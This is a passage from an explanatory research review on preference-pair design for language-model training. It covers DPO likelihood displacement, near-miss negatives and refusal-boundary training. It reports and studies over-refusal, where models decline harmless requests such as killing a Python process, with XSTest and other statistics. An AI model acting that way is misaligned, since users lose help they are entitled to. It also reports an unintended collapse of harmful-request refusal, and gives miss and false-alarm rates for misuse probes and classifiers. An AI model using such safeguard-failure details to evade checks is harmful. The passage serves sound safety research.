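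In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) asked which ties are worth adding. A tie teaches nothing if the model already scores both responses equally, so they picked the ties with the largest gap between the model's two scores, the equivalent of hard negatives. The table shows accuracy after adding 500 ties, in cases where the irrelevant features pointed to the wrong response. In the emoji task, the safer response was always right, and in the training data it usually had more emojis.

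| Task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

For hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones, which is good evidence that selection improves sample efficiency. But the researchers had built the irrelevant features into both tasks, so they could make ties in which both options were certain to be equally good. In ordinary preference data, a large gap between the model's scores for two responses may mean that one really is better. A method that selects for large gaps would then pick out mislabelled ties, just as hard-negative mining picks out mislabelled negatives.

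In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used controlled pairs without training on them. They made superficial changes to each chosen response, such as to its formatting or tone, and measured how much the reward model's score moved. If it moved a lot, the original pair counted for less in that step of training. On the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, this raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model based on Qwen3-4B and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one based on Qwen3-8B. When they measured the score changes only once, before training, the smaller model's accuracy was 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. A model's shortcuts develop as it trains, so the pairs' weights have to be updated during training. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead tries to separate relevant from irrelevant features inside the reward model.

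### Finding the one wrong step

A ten-step solution to a mathematics problem may contain only one wrong step. If the whole solution is the rejected response, DPO lowers the probability of the correct steps too. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) tried to identify the step that made the solution wrong.

The researchers first fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model then attempted the same problems, and the researchers collected its wrong solutions. To find the critical error in a wrong solution, they had the model continue from each step several times and recorded how often it still reached the right answer. For example, if the success rate was 70% after the first step, 65% after the second and 5% after the third, the third step was the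 critical error. They cut the wrong solution off there and used it as the rejected response, with a correct solution as the chosen one.

This method reached about the same accuracy as fine-tuning on correct solutions alone, using one-eighth as many problems. That comparison leaves out the computation needed to sample and continue the wrong solutions. Contrast accounts for only part of the saving, because fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions already had the same effect as doubling the number of problems.

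Adding problems also improved accuracy slowly in this setting. Based on the curves Setlur and colleagues fitted, eight times as many problems would reduce errors by about 27% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and by about 10% on the harder MATH benchmark. The gain in accuracy is real but smaller than a reader might expect from "eightfold".

The choice of pairs mattered a great deal. Standard DPO, which paired correct solutions with entire incorrect ones, did no better than fine-tuning on correct solutions. One reason is that a solution can reach the right answer despite a bad step. In one example, a model had to work out how much more money Betty needed for a $100 wallet. It needlessly doubled the price to $200, then ignored the doubled price and got the right answer of $5. If that solution is the chosen response, training rewards the needless doubling too. Errors on MATH fell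 further when Setlur and colleagues also looked for such steps in correct solutions and added rejected responses that ended with them.

The theory behind the method assumes a strict contrast, in which both responses share every step up to the critical one and then diverge. In most of the experiments, however, the chosen response was a separate solution that could differ from the rejected one starting at the first line. The method's success therefore shows that locating the error helps, but it does not isolate the effect of a single difference. The method also needs reliable estimates of where a solution went wrong. In a simple path-finding task, it did not help when the model had already memorized its training data, because the success rates no longer showed which step was critical.

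## Why can nearly identical preference pairs backfire?

Training with DPO on two very similar responses can make both less likely, and the probability they lose can go to an answer worse than either. This can happen even when the rejected response matches the chosen one except for a single fault, which the early near-miss programs suggest is the ideal preference pair.

### How the loss can fall while the better answer becomes less likely

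The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards, and suppressing the rejected response can widen that gap more than promoting the chosen one. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) mapped the loss for a model that initially gives the chosen response a probability of 40% and the rejected one 10%. The table shows the loss for two possible results of training, with β at 0.1.

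| | Chosen | Rejected | Ratio | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 10% | 4 | 0.69 |
| Chosen response doubles | 80% | 5% | 16 | 0.63 |
| Chosen response halves | 20% | 0.1% | 200 | 0.52 |

The loss is lowest in the last row, although the chosen response has become half as likely. A response that starts at 40% can become at most 2.5 times as likely, but the rejected response can become any number of times less likely. Cutting the rejected response's probability to zero therefore minimizes the loss, almost regardless of what happens to the chosen one. In the last row, the two responses together lose 30 percentage points of probability, which must go to other responses.

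Training can lower the loss while also lowering the average log-probability of the chosen responses, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to responses as good as the chosen ones, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

### "No", "Never" and "Yes"

Other researchers had blamed displacement on long responses, large datasets or models with too little capacity. Razin and colleagues removed long responses and large datasets by training on a single prompt per run, with one-word responses. Each prompt was a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned three models to give the chosen word, then trained them with DPO to favour it over another word. The table shows how far the chosen word's probability had fallen at its lowest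 point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 96% → 27% | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 99% → 77% | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | "Yes", variants of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "no" |
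| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | "No", "Never", "Maybe", variants of "sure" |

The chosen word lost probability in every case. When the two words had opposite meanings, the probability went to harmless variants, such as the chosen word in lower case. When they had similar meanings, much of it went to words that meant the opposite of the chosen word.

Nearly identical pairs can backfire because of how a language model picks a word. The model computes an internal vector, called a hidden embedding, and scores each word in its vocabulary by how closely that word's vector matches it. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. In this invented example, each word has only two features.

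| Word | Negativity | Emphasis | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 60% | 42% |
| Never | 1.5 | 1 | −1.75 | 10% | 2% |
| Yes | −1 | 0 | +0.5 | 30% | 56% |

Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives −0.5 for negativity and −1 for emphasis, so training makes the hidden embedding less negative and less emphatic. This lowers the probability of "Never" most, but it also lowers the probability of "No", which is itself negative, and raises the probability of "Yes". The loss still falls because "No" goes from six times as likely as "Never" to 21 times as likely. Training on "No" over "Yes" instead would have made the hidden embedding more negative, and both "No" and "Never" would have become more likely.

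The example leaves out that training also adjusts the words' own vectors, which has the opposite effect of raising the chosen word's score. Razin and colleagues prove that with one prompt and one-word responses, the chosen word cannot become less likely if the hidden embedding stays fixed. The damage therefore comes from changing the hidden embedding, which all the words share.

### Similar to the model, not on the page

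Longer responses have a hidden embedding for each token. Razin and colleagues' analysis predicts that displacement will be worse when the embeddings for the two responses have more in common. They measure this with the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. If C is the sum of the hidden embeddings for the chosen response and R is the sum for the rejected one, then

**CHES = C · R − C · C**

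The first term measures how much the two responses overlap inside the model, and the second subtracts the chosen response's overlap with itself. Two identical responses score zero, and a pair with less in common usually scores below zero. The score tends to rise when the rejected response is longer, because R then has more terms. To remove this effect, Razin and colleagues also use a version in which C and R are averages instead of sums.

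To test the score, they ranked the pairs in two standard preference datasets from least to most similar. They took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained a model on each group separately. The chosen responses lost more probability when the pairs were more similar, and gained probability in the least similar group. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the order of the groups by similarity exactly matched their order by displacement for all three models.

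Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, did not predict displacement, although earlier work had suggested it would. In almost every group of pairs selected by edit distance, the chosen responses became more likely. Two responses can share few words and both be refusals, like "Sorry, I can't help with that" and "I won't explain how to do this", or look almost identical and have opposite meanings, like "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that".

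### Training that was meant to strengthen refusal

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models better at refusing harmful requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. Another model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both had the same label, a reward model picked the better one.

DPO on these pairs had the opposite of the intended effect. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of the smaller Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. Every prompt was unsafe and no part of the training aimed to make the models more helpful, so a trade-off against over-refusal doesn't explain the drops.

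The two models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of prompts both responses were refusals. Training on such a pair is like teaching a model to prefer "No" over "Never". As training makes the rejected refusal less likely, the preferred refusal also becomes less likely, and compliant answers become more likely. The refusal rate dropped even when the researchers trained only on pairs in which both responses were refusals.

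Training on pairs filtered by the length-adjusted CHES score raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. The researchers kept only the 5% of pairs that were least similar, and found that keeping up to 15% also worked. Adding a fine-tuning term for the chosen responses to the loss also raised the refusal rate, but by less.

That extra term needs careful tuning. According to Cho and colleagues, with common settings it pushes the chosen response up at least ten times as strongly as the DPO term does, so it can pull the model far from where it started. They propose instead replacing the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and original values. The mixture cannot reach zero, so the model cannot keep reducing the loss indefinitely by suppressing that response. For a single pair, they prove that the chosen response keeps at least a fixed share of its original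 probability as long as the loss keeps falling.

When both responses in a pair refuse a harmful request, both are correct, so the rejected one is effectively a mislabelled negative rather than a near miss. The pairs that survived the filter more often contained one refusal and one compliant answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence against training on pairs in which both responses are right, but weaker evidence against using a rejected response that is almost right.

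### Wrong answers from smaller models

In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied preference pairs in which the rejected response was certainly wrong. They trained four Qwen2.5 student models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, to write code. Each student first learned to imitate correct programs by GPT-4o, then went through DPO on 24,248 new problems. In each pair, the chosen response was another correct GPT-4o program, and the rejected response was a program that failed at least one test. For each student, only the source of the rejected programs varied.

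A student model trained to imitate GPT-4o already assigns high probability to the mistakes it makes, so its own wrong programs are what this report calls hard negatives. The table shows the average success rate over four attempts at each of 5,000 held-out problems. The last column gives the range across smaller Qwen2.5 models.

| Student | Before DPO | More fine-tuning, no rejected programs | Student's own wrong programs | Same, from before it imitated GPT-4o | Smaller models' wrong programs |
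|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55.6 | 56.3 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 57.4–58.5 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 61.6–62.6 |
| 32B | 62.9 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 63.9 | 64.7–65.5 |
| 72B | 65.2 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 66.7–67.5 |

Programs from every smaller model gave better results than either set of the student's own programs. For the 7B and 14B students, training on their own mistakes was worse than not doing DPO. Cai and colleagues also estimate that generating the programs with smaller models took between one-hundredth and half as much computation.

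Students trained on their own mistakes became less reliable, but they could still solve about as many problems. The 14B student solved 73.7% of problems at least once in four attempts when trained on its own mistakes, compared with 73.1% to 74.0% when the mistakes came from smaller models. The advantage of using smaller models' mistakes was less consistent in mathematics. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the 72B student scored slightly lower when trained on wrong answers from three of the four smaller Qwen models than when trained on its own.

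In another experiment, the researchers gradually replaced the 14B model's original wrong programs with ones from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The success rate rose at every step:

| Share from the smaller model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 59.73% | 61.58% | 62.04% | 62.67% | 63.28% |

### Gibberish, shuffled code and answers to other problems

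Smaller models don't necessarily make more instructive mistakes. To find out how much the mistakes mattered, Cai and colleagues replaced the rejected programs with progressively less meaningful text. In one version, they gave each problem a wrong program written for a different problem. In another, they also shuffled that program's tokens, which destroyed its syntax and logic. In a third, they used gibberish of the same length.

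| Rejected text | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 56.3 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| Gibberish | 57.4 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 65.2 |
| Shuffled program for another problem | 57.9 | 61.7 | 65.2 | 65.7 |
| Program for another problem | 58.6 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 66.4 |
| Program for the same problem | 58.5 | 62.6 | 65.5 | 67.5 |

Gibberish added almost nothing for the three larger students, but even shuffled code helped. Matching the wrong program to its problem changed scores by −0.1 to 1.2 points, less than half the total gain for every student. Most of the benefit therefore did not come from comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Hamdan and Yuret's negative head also gained something from wrong answers to unrelated questions.

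Cai and colleagues suggest that a good rejected response looks like an attempt at the task but is not already likely under the student model. To test the second condition, they had each source write eight programs per problem and selected either likelier or less likely ones. They matched the selected programs for length and share of tests passed. The less likely programs gave better results for all five sources, by 0.5 to 1.3 points.

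But likelihood cannot be the only reason the 0.5B source's programs helped more. Its likelier programs had about the same per-token likelihood as the 14B source's less likely ones, yet the 14B student reached 62.8% with those 0.5B programs and only 59.9% with the 14B programs.

### Two near misses for the same program

Cai and colleagues also use a small example to explain why a near miss can be a weak contrast. The task is to return the largest number in a list, and the correct program is `max(xs)`. The table shows what two wrong programs return for the list [−3, −1].

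| Program | Output | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `max(xs)` | −1 | nothing |
| `min(xs)` | −3 | picks the smallest number |
| `max(0, max(xs))` | 0 | never returns a negative number |

Both wrong programs differ from the correct one in a single respect, so Winston might have accepted either as a near miss. But rejecting `min(xs)` strengthens the tendency to pick the largest number, while rejecting `max(0, max(xs))` only discourages the unnecessary zero. The second rejection doesn't strengthen that tendency because both programs in the pair pick the largest number.

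Which pair is better depends on what the student still gets wrong. In Cai and colleagues' simplified model, rejecting the program with the zero is better only if discouraging the zero improves performance more than twice as fast as strengthening the choice of the largest number. A student that already picks the largest number but often adds a zero could meet this condition. For most other students, the program with the zero is probably less useful to reject, even though it looks more sophisticated.

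### Does the rejected response matter much at all?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that developers should focus mainly on the quality of the chosen response. They used a reward model to sort responses to each prompt into five quality levels, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs from different levels. On the UltraFeedback prompts, when the rejected response was always the worst one, raising the chosen response from the second-lowest level to the highest increased the AlpacaEval score from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they kept the chosen response at the highest level and varied the rejected one, the score stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%.

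Improving the chosen responses also widens the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses, so Pan and colleagues separated the two effects. When the gap was roughly constant, improving the chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points. When the chosen responses were identical, widening the gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

They give a theoretical reason as well. If π_w and π_l are the probabilities with which a response appears as the chosen and the rejected one, the model that minimizes the DPO loss satisfies

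**π(response) ∝ π_ref(response) × (π_w / π_l)^(1/β)**

Changing the rejected responses has little effect if it changes their distribution, π_l, only where good responses are rare. For example, it may not matter whether a rejected response is bad or terrible. But if the rejected responses are distributed almost like the chosen ones, the ratio between the two distributions is close to 1 everywhere, so there is little to learn from the pairs.

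The derivation assumes that each prompt's chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently. In a contrast pair, somebody writes one response to match the other, so the formula leaves out the similarity that is supposed to make near misses useful.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found a much larger effect of the rejected answer. They had each of four models write 200 answers per prompt, scored the answers with a reward model and tried 21 ways of pairing a higher-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one. The best pairing usually had a chosen answer two standard deviations above the average and a rejected answer two standard deviations below it. With that pairing, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 48.2% on AlpacaEval. It scored 34.6% with the same chosen answers but rejected answers one standard deviation above the average.

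Pairing the best of 200 answers with the very worst was not ideal either. It scored about three points below the top combination, although it produced the lowest training loss. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. As a substitute that needs fewer samples than finding an answer two standard deviations below average, they recommend the worst of five. If scores are normally distributed, that answer is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so their recommendation gives a milder contrast than their main experiment suggests.

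The two studies probably disagree because Pan and colleagues' model could learn by imitating good answers from other models, whereas every answer in Xiao and colleagues' experiment came from the model being trained. An answer one standard deviation above the average is better than about 84% of what that model writes, so using it as the rejected response discourages some of the model's better answers. Even so, none of the 21 combinations left any of the four models worse on AlpacaEval than before DPO. Pairs with a small gap were a poor use of data, but they did not cause the kind of collapse seen in the refusal experiment.

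### Wrong labels and a different loss

Small gaps in quality also make labels less reliable. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a score gap of 0.2 means people choose the better response only 55% of the time. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked five public preference datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, the reward model's ranking matched the label on only 70% to 80% of pairs, and the researchers suggest that near-identical responses may be part of the reason. The ranking matched more often on the fifth dataset, which contains only code, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easier to spot. Some of the harm from close pairs may therefore come from training on labels that favor the worse response.

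Many developers discard preference pairs whose two responses have similar ratings. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that such pairs are useful with a loss other than DPO's. When they trained models with DPO on sets of 5,000 pairs, results were worse for sets with smaller rating gaps. They then used DPO only on pairs with larger gaps, starting with the largest, and finished with ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses from the roughly 7,400 pairs with the smallest gaps.

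This raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 9.4% with standard DPO to 14.4%. Part of the gain came from the order of the pairs, and the final fine-tuning added more than discarding the close pairs did. The score was sensitive to how much data the researchers moved from DPO to fine-tuning. When they moved about half, it fell to 3.8%, about its level before any preference training. The method also lowered Llama's score on Arena-Hard, another test that uses a language model as judge.

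Fine-tuning ignores the rejected response, so the experiment shows that close pairs often contain a chosen response worth imitating, but not that a model can learn from the small difference between the two responses. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' anchored loss used both responses, so it is better evidence that changing the objective can make the contrast itself useful.

### Which of these findings conflict?

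These studies define closeness in different ways and test different things.

| Study | A pair is close if | Loss for close pairs | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues | the responses have similar hidden embeddings | DPO | refusing harmful requests |
| Cai and colleagues | the rejected program is likely under the student | DPO | writing correct code |
| Pan and colleagues | their reward scores are similar | DPO | general benchmarks |
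| Xiao and colleagues | their reward scores are similar | DPO | general chat quality |
| Pang and colleagues | their ratings are similar | fine-tuning | general chat quality |

A pair can be close by one of these measures and far apart by another. `max(xs)` and `min(xs)` differ by two letters, but only one is correct. Two refusals can have similar hidden embeddings and very different reward scores. So the success of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' revised answers does not contradict the refusal experiment. Their revisions kept some of the original wording, but a different kind of similarity predicted displacement, and the clear gains came when they trained with a loss other than DPO.

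The results on a model's own mistakes are also compatible. Most of Cai and colleagues' student models gained no more from DPO than from fine-tuning. The same was true of Setlur and colleagues' models until the researchers identified the incorrect step. Cai and colleagues did not try this.

Results conflict on how much the rejected response matters. Cai and colleagues changed the 7B student's score by almost six points while keeping the chosen programs the same, whereas Pan and colleagues changed theirs by at most three points. The formula from Pan and colleagues may explain part of this difference, since a student that imitates GPT-4o writes wrong programs that resemble GPT-4o's correct ones. But it does not explain why shuffled code should work better than gibberish.

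Only the refusal experiment tested a task boundary, and in most of its pairs both responses fell on the same side. None of the five studies isolated the case that matters most for near misses, in which two nearly identical responses fall on opposite sides of the boundary. The closest is the one-word experiment with "Yes" as the chosen response and "No" as the rejected one. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but the words that became more likely were other ways of writing "yes".

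## Can near misses teach an assistant when to act and when to decline?

Before an assistant answers a request, it may have to decide whether to refuse, call a tool, or load a skill (a package of instructions). The near misses for refusal are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and those for tools and skills are requests that seem to need one but don't. Errors on both sides matter, because an assistant that refuses everything never helps an attacker but also fails everyone with a harmless request.

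### Killing a Python process

A programmer who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a program, but the same question about a person is harmful. A model that learned to refuse from harmful requests like this may rely on the word "kill" and refuse the programmer too. Declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called *over-refusal*.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of when assistants act and when they decline. It has 250 harmless prompts of ten types, such as words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), violence in video games, and questions about historical events. It also has 200 harmful counterparts, made by minimally editing the harmless prompts, following the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues.

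The harmful prompts are included to catch models that comply with everything. A small model from Mistral fully refused only 0.8% of the harmless prompts, but it also complied with the most dangerous prompts. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 22%. Without those instructions, full refusals fell to 14%. GPT-4 did best, fully refusing only 6.4% of the harmless prompts while refusing all but one of the harmful ones.

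These models are old, and newer ones often refuse far fewer harmless requests. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, refuses only 2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. But over-refusal returns when developers train such a model to refuse something new.

### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, measured how far refusal spreads to harmless requests. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from harmful training prompts and keep everything else. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving the documents legally and securely.

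They then trained a version of Llama 3 that had no safeguards. Before training, it refused 3.6% of these near misses. After training only on harmful prompts with refusals, it refused all of them. Mixing in ordinary harmless data lowered this only to 71%. When GPT-4o reworded the near misses loosely enough to lose some of their original details, the rate was 45%. Refusal therefore spread most to the requests closest to the harmful ones, and ordinary data did little to prevent this.

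The obvious remedy is to train on the near misses. Xue and colleagues compared 248 near misses with about 22,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The table shows their results averaged over five harmless and three harmful benchmarks.

| Model and training method | Harmless refused, ordinary data | Harmless refused, near misses | Harmful not refused, ordinary data | Harmful not refused, near misses |
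|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, fine-tuning | 89.6% | 28.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuning | 67.5% | 28.5% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Llama 2, fine-tuning against forced openings | 57.3% | 22.2% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | 34.9% | 16.2% | 2.8% | 13.3% |

In every row, near misses more than halved over-refusal with about one-ninetieth as many harmless examples, but they also let more harmful requests through. Safety training still increased over-refusal with either kind of data. Before safety training, the models refused between 4% and 14% of harmless requests, though they also failed to refuse between 49% and 86% of harmful ones.

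The results for fine-tuning on ordinary data look unusually bad. Llama 3 fine-tuned this way refused 96% of school mathematics problems. Other researchers have trained far more usable models on mixtures of Alpaca and refusals, so the advantage of near misses over a well-tuned mixture is probably smaller than the table suggests.

A comparison between closer and more distant near misses avoids this problem. With the original near misses, Llama 3 refused 21% of ordinary chat requests and failed to refuse 8.0% of harmful ones. The figures were 55% and 3.5% with a looser set, which could drop one detail from each request, and 60% and 4.2% with the loosest set. The closest examples reduced over-refusal the most, but also weakened refusal of harmful requests the most.

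### Refusing propaganda but not politics

An assistant sometimes needs to decline some requests about a topic and answer others. For example, the developers of a civics tutor may want it to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to teach Qwen3-8B this distinction.

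Training on about 40,000 harmful political prompts paired with refusals raised the model's refusal rate on such prompts from 9.5% to 84.8%. It also raised the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts from 2% to 74%, even though most of those prompts have nothing to do with politics.

The researchers had a language model turn harmful training prompts into pairs of prompts on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless, to mark the boundary more precisely. They added 4,986 of the harmless prompts to a training set with about 32,000 refusals, then tested the trained model on 1,539 new pairs.

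| | Without harmless near misses | With harmless near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused | 32.9% | 4.2% |
| Harmful prompts not refused | 8.1% | 12.3% |

Over-refusal fell by 29 points, while missed refusals rose by four. That rise means the model missed 50% more harmful prompts than before, which could matter a great deal if the harm is serious.

López-Ávila and colleagues don't report contrast consistency, but their two error rates put limits on it. Without the near misses, the model was right about only 67.1% of the harmless prompts, so it was right about both halves of at most 67.1% of the pairs. With them, its errors could have affected at most 16.5% of the pairs, so it was right about both halves of at least 83.5%. The boundary therefore became more precise, and the model didn't just trade one kind of error for the other.

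The new pairs came from the same generator as the training pairs, so the result may be weaker on requests from real users. The experiment also covers only one topic and one model. Because the near misses were extra data, the experiment doesn't show how much better they worked than the same number of less closely matched prompts would have.

López-Ávila and colleagues also penalized changes from the original model's predictions on the harmless prompts, which may have helped. Turner and colleagues used a similar penalty to confine bad advice to medicine. Over-refusal also depended on where the answers came from. In a separate comparison using general harmless prompts, over-refusal on XSTest was 15.2% with answers from an outside dataset and 5.2% with answers that Qwen3-8B had written itself and another model had checked.

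### Adding near misses is not always enough

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) got little benefit from simply adding near misses to the training data. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals, with and without the harmless prompts from XSTest. They then tried using those prompts in a separate stage before fine-tuning, where contrastive learning pushed the model's internal representations of 250 harmless near misses away from those of 500 harmful prompts.

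The first figure in each cell is the share of alarming-looking but harmless prompts that the model answered, averaged over four benchmarks other than XSTest. The second is the share of harmful prompts that it handled safely.

| Model | Standard training | Near misses added to fine-tuning | Near misses in a separate contrastive stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78%, 72% | 78%, 77% | 88%, 81% |
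| Qwen2.5-7B | 72%, 95% | 78%, 95% | 88%, 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 82%, 93% | 82%, 91% | 92%, 91% |

The separate stage raised the first figure by 10 to 16 points and lowered the second by at most two. It also lowered Llama-3-8B's score on one set of science questions from 45% to 39%, and a judge model chose its answers over the standard version's only 46% of the time.

Lu and colleagues attribute the gain to the model learning to separate the two kinds of prompt. If a model represents them almost identically, training it to refuse one will also make it more likely to refuse the other. But near misses also made up a third of the prompts in the separate stage, compared with only about 1% of the data in fine-tuning. The experiments on shares of counterexamples suggest that 1% is often too little. In Xue and colleagues' training, by contrast, near misses were the only harmless data, and they came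 from the prompts the model was learning to refuse.

Another approach is to change the responses. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each response in a safety dataset into a stock refusal and an explanation of why the request was harmful. They found that the stock refusals encouraged models to rely on superficial cues. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals and kept safety at a comparable level. Explanations teach a narrower boundary, perhaps because each one has to address what is wrong with a particular request, whereas "I can't help with that" fits any request.

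All these methods contrast requests. They therefore avoid the pairs of near-identical refusals that made Razin and colleagues' models refuse less often.

### Harmless near misses in misuse detectors

Developers also use separate detectors to catch harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors for cyberattacks that informed the ones Google now runs on Gemini. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes as input the internal activations the main model has already computed, so running it takes very little extra compute.

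Cybersecurity has many near misses because defenders ask about the same things as attackers. Experts at Google DeepMind collected harmless requests that looked like attacks, such as a request to explain how hackers exploited a known flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach. They also generated harmless conversations that stayed on security topics for several turns. They call both kinds "hard negatives", though they chose them for their resemblance to attacks and not by a model's scores.

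The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they prompted to do the same job.

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short near misses flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Multi-turn near misses flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |

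The probe flagged near misses about ten times as often as ordinary requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged them almost 50 times as often on short requests. The percentages suggest that the two near-miss tests contained only about 149 and 61 examples, so small differences between the detectors could be due to chance.

Kramár and colleagues deliberately accept false alarms on near misses. In their overall score, a missed attack counts two and a half times as much as a false alarm on a near miss, and a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts 25 times as much. Almost all real traffic is harmless and unrelated to security, so even a tiny error rate there would affect many people. They also set the alarm threshold using data that contained no near misses.

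It's hard to tell how much the near misses helped. The researchers include them in the training data, but their breakdown of the 3,175 training examples lists only attacks and ordinary requests. They also don't report results for a probe trained without near misses.

A detector may also be unable to tell two requests apart, whatever its training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's misuse classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors at the same robustness to attacks.

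### When no tool fits

In tool use, an assistant has to decide whether to call a tool and, if not, what to do instead. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) distinguishes four responses: calling a tool, asking for missing information, admitting that the available tools can't help, and answering directly. All its questions need live data, a database or some other tool, so a direct answer is always made up.

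They started with existing questions that had a correct tool call and used a language model, Mixtral 8x22B, to write two near misses for each where possible:

- **Missing information.** They picked one piece of information that the tool requires and had Mixtral remove it from the question. The assistant should now ask for it.
- **No suitable tool.** Mixtral wrote a related question that the tool can't answer. For example, an assistant might have access to student records when the user wants grades. The assistant should now admit that it can't help.

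The fine-tuning set had 2,000 examples of each correct response (calling a tool, asking and admitting). For preference training, Ross and colleagues used 4,500 questions that called for a tool and 3,000 that called for each of the other two responses. The chosen response was the correct one, and the rejected response was a wrong type of behaviour. To protect the model's ability to call tools, they added pairs in which the rejected response was a near miss, meaning that both responses were tool calls but the rejected one had a fault, such as a wrong value or a missing parameter.

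The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. The last two columns come from BFCL, an independent benchmark for tool use.

| Training | Correct type of response | Called a tool when it had none | BFCL: correct tool calls | BFCL: ignored irrelevant tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tool data | 49.1% | 19% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| Plus When2Call, fine-tuning | 68.2% | 7.0% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
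| Plus When2Call, preference training | 70.0% | 1.2% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Fine-tuning made the model better at holding back but worse at calling tools when it should. Preference training avoided that loss, except in a 4-billion-parameter version, where it only reduced it. In that version, correct tool calls fell from 57.9% to 51.7% after fine-tuning, but only to 54.0% after preference training.

The 4-billion-parameter model again became too reluctant to call tools when Ross and colleagues instead used easy negatives, which paired tools at random with unrelated questions. Any negative example can teach a model to avoid calling tools in general, so the training data also needs enough positives. Fine-tuning worked best with twice as many examples that included tool calls as examples that didn't.

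Contrast alone may not explain the advantage of preference training, because its dataset was larger and included the extra pairs of tool calls. Training on When2Call also taught the models particular phrases for declining, which complicates scoring by the probability of fixed answers. But when GPT-4 Turbo classified the models' own free-form responses, the preference-trained models had an even larger lead.

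### Twenty test requests for one skill

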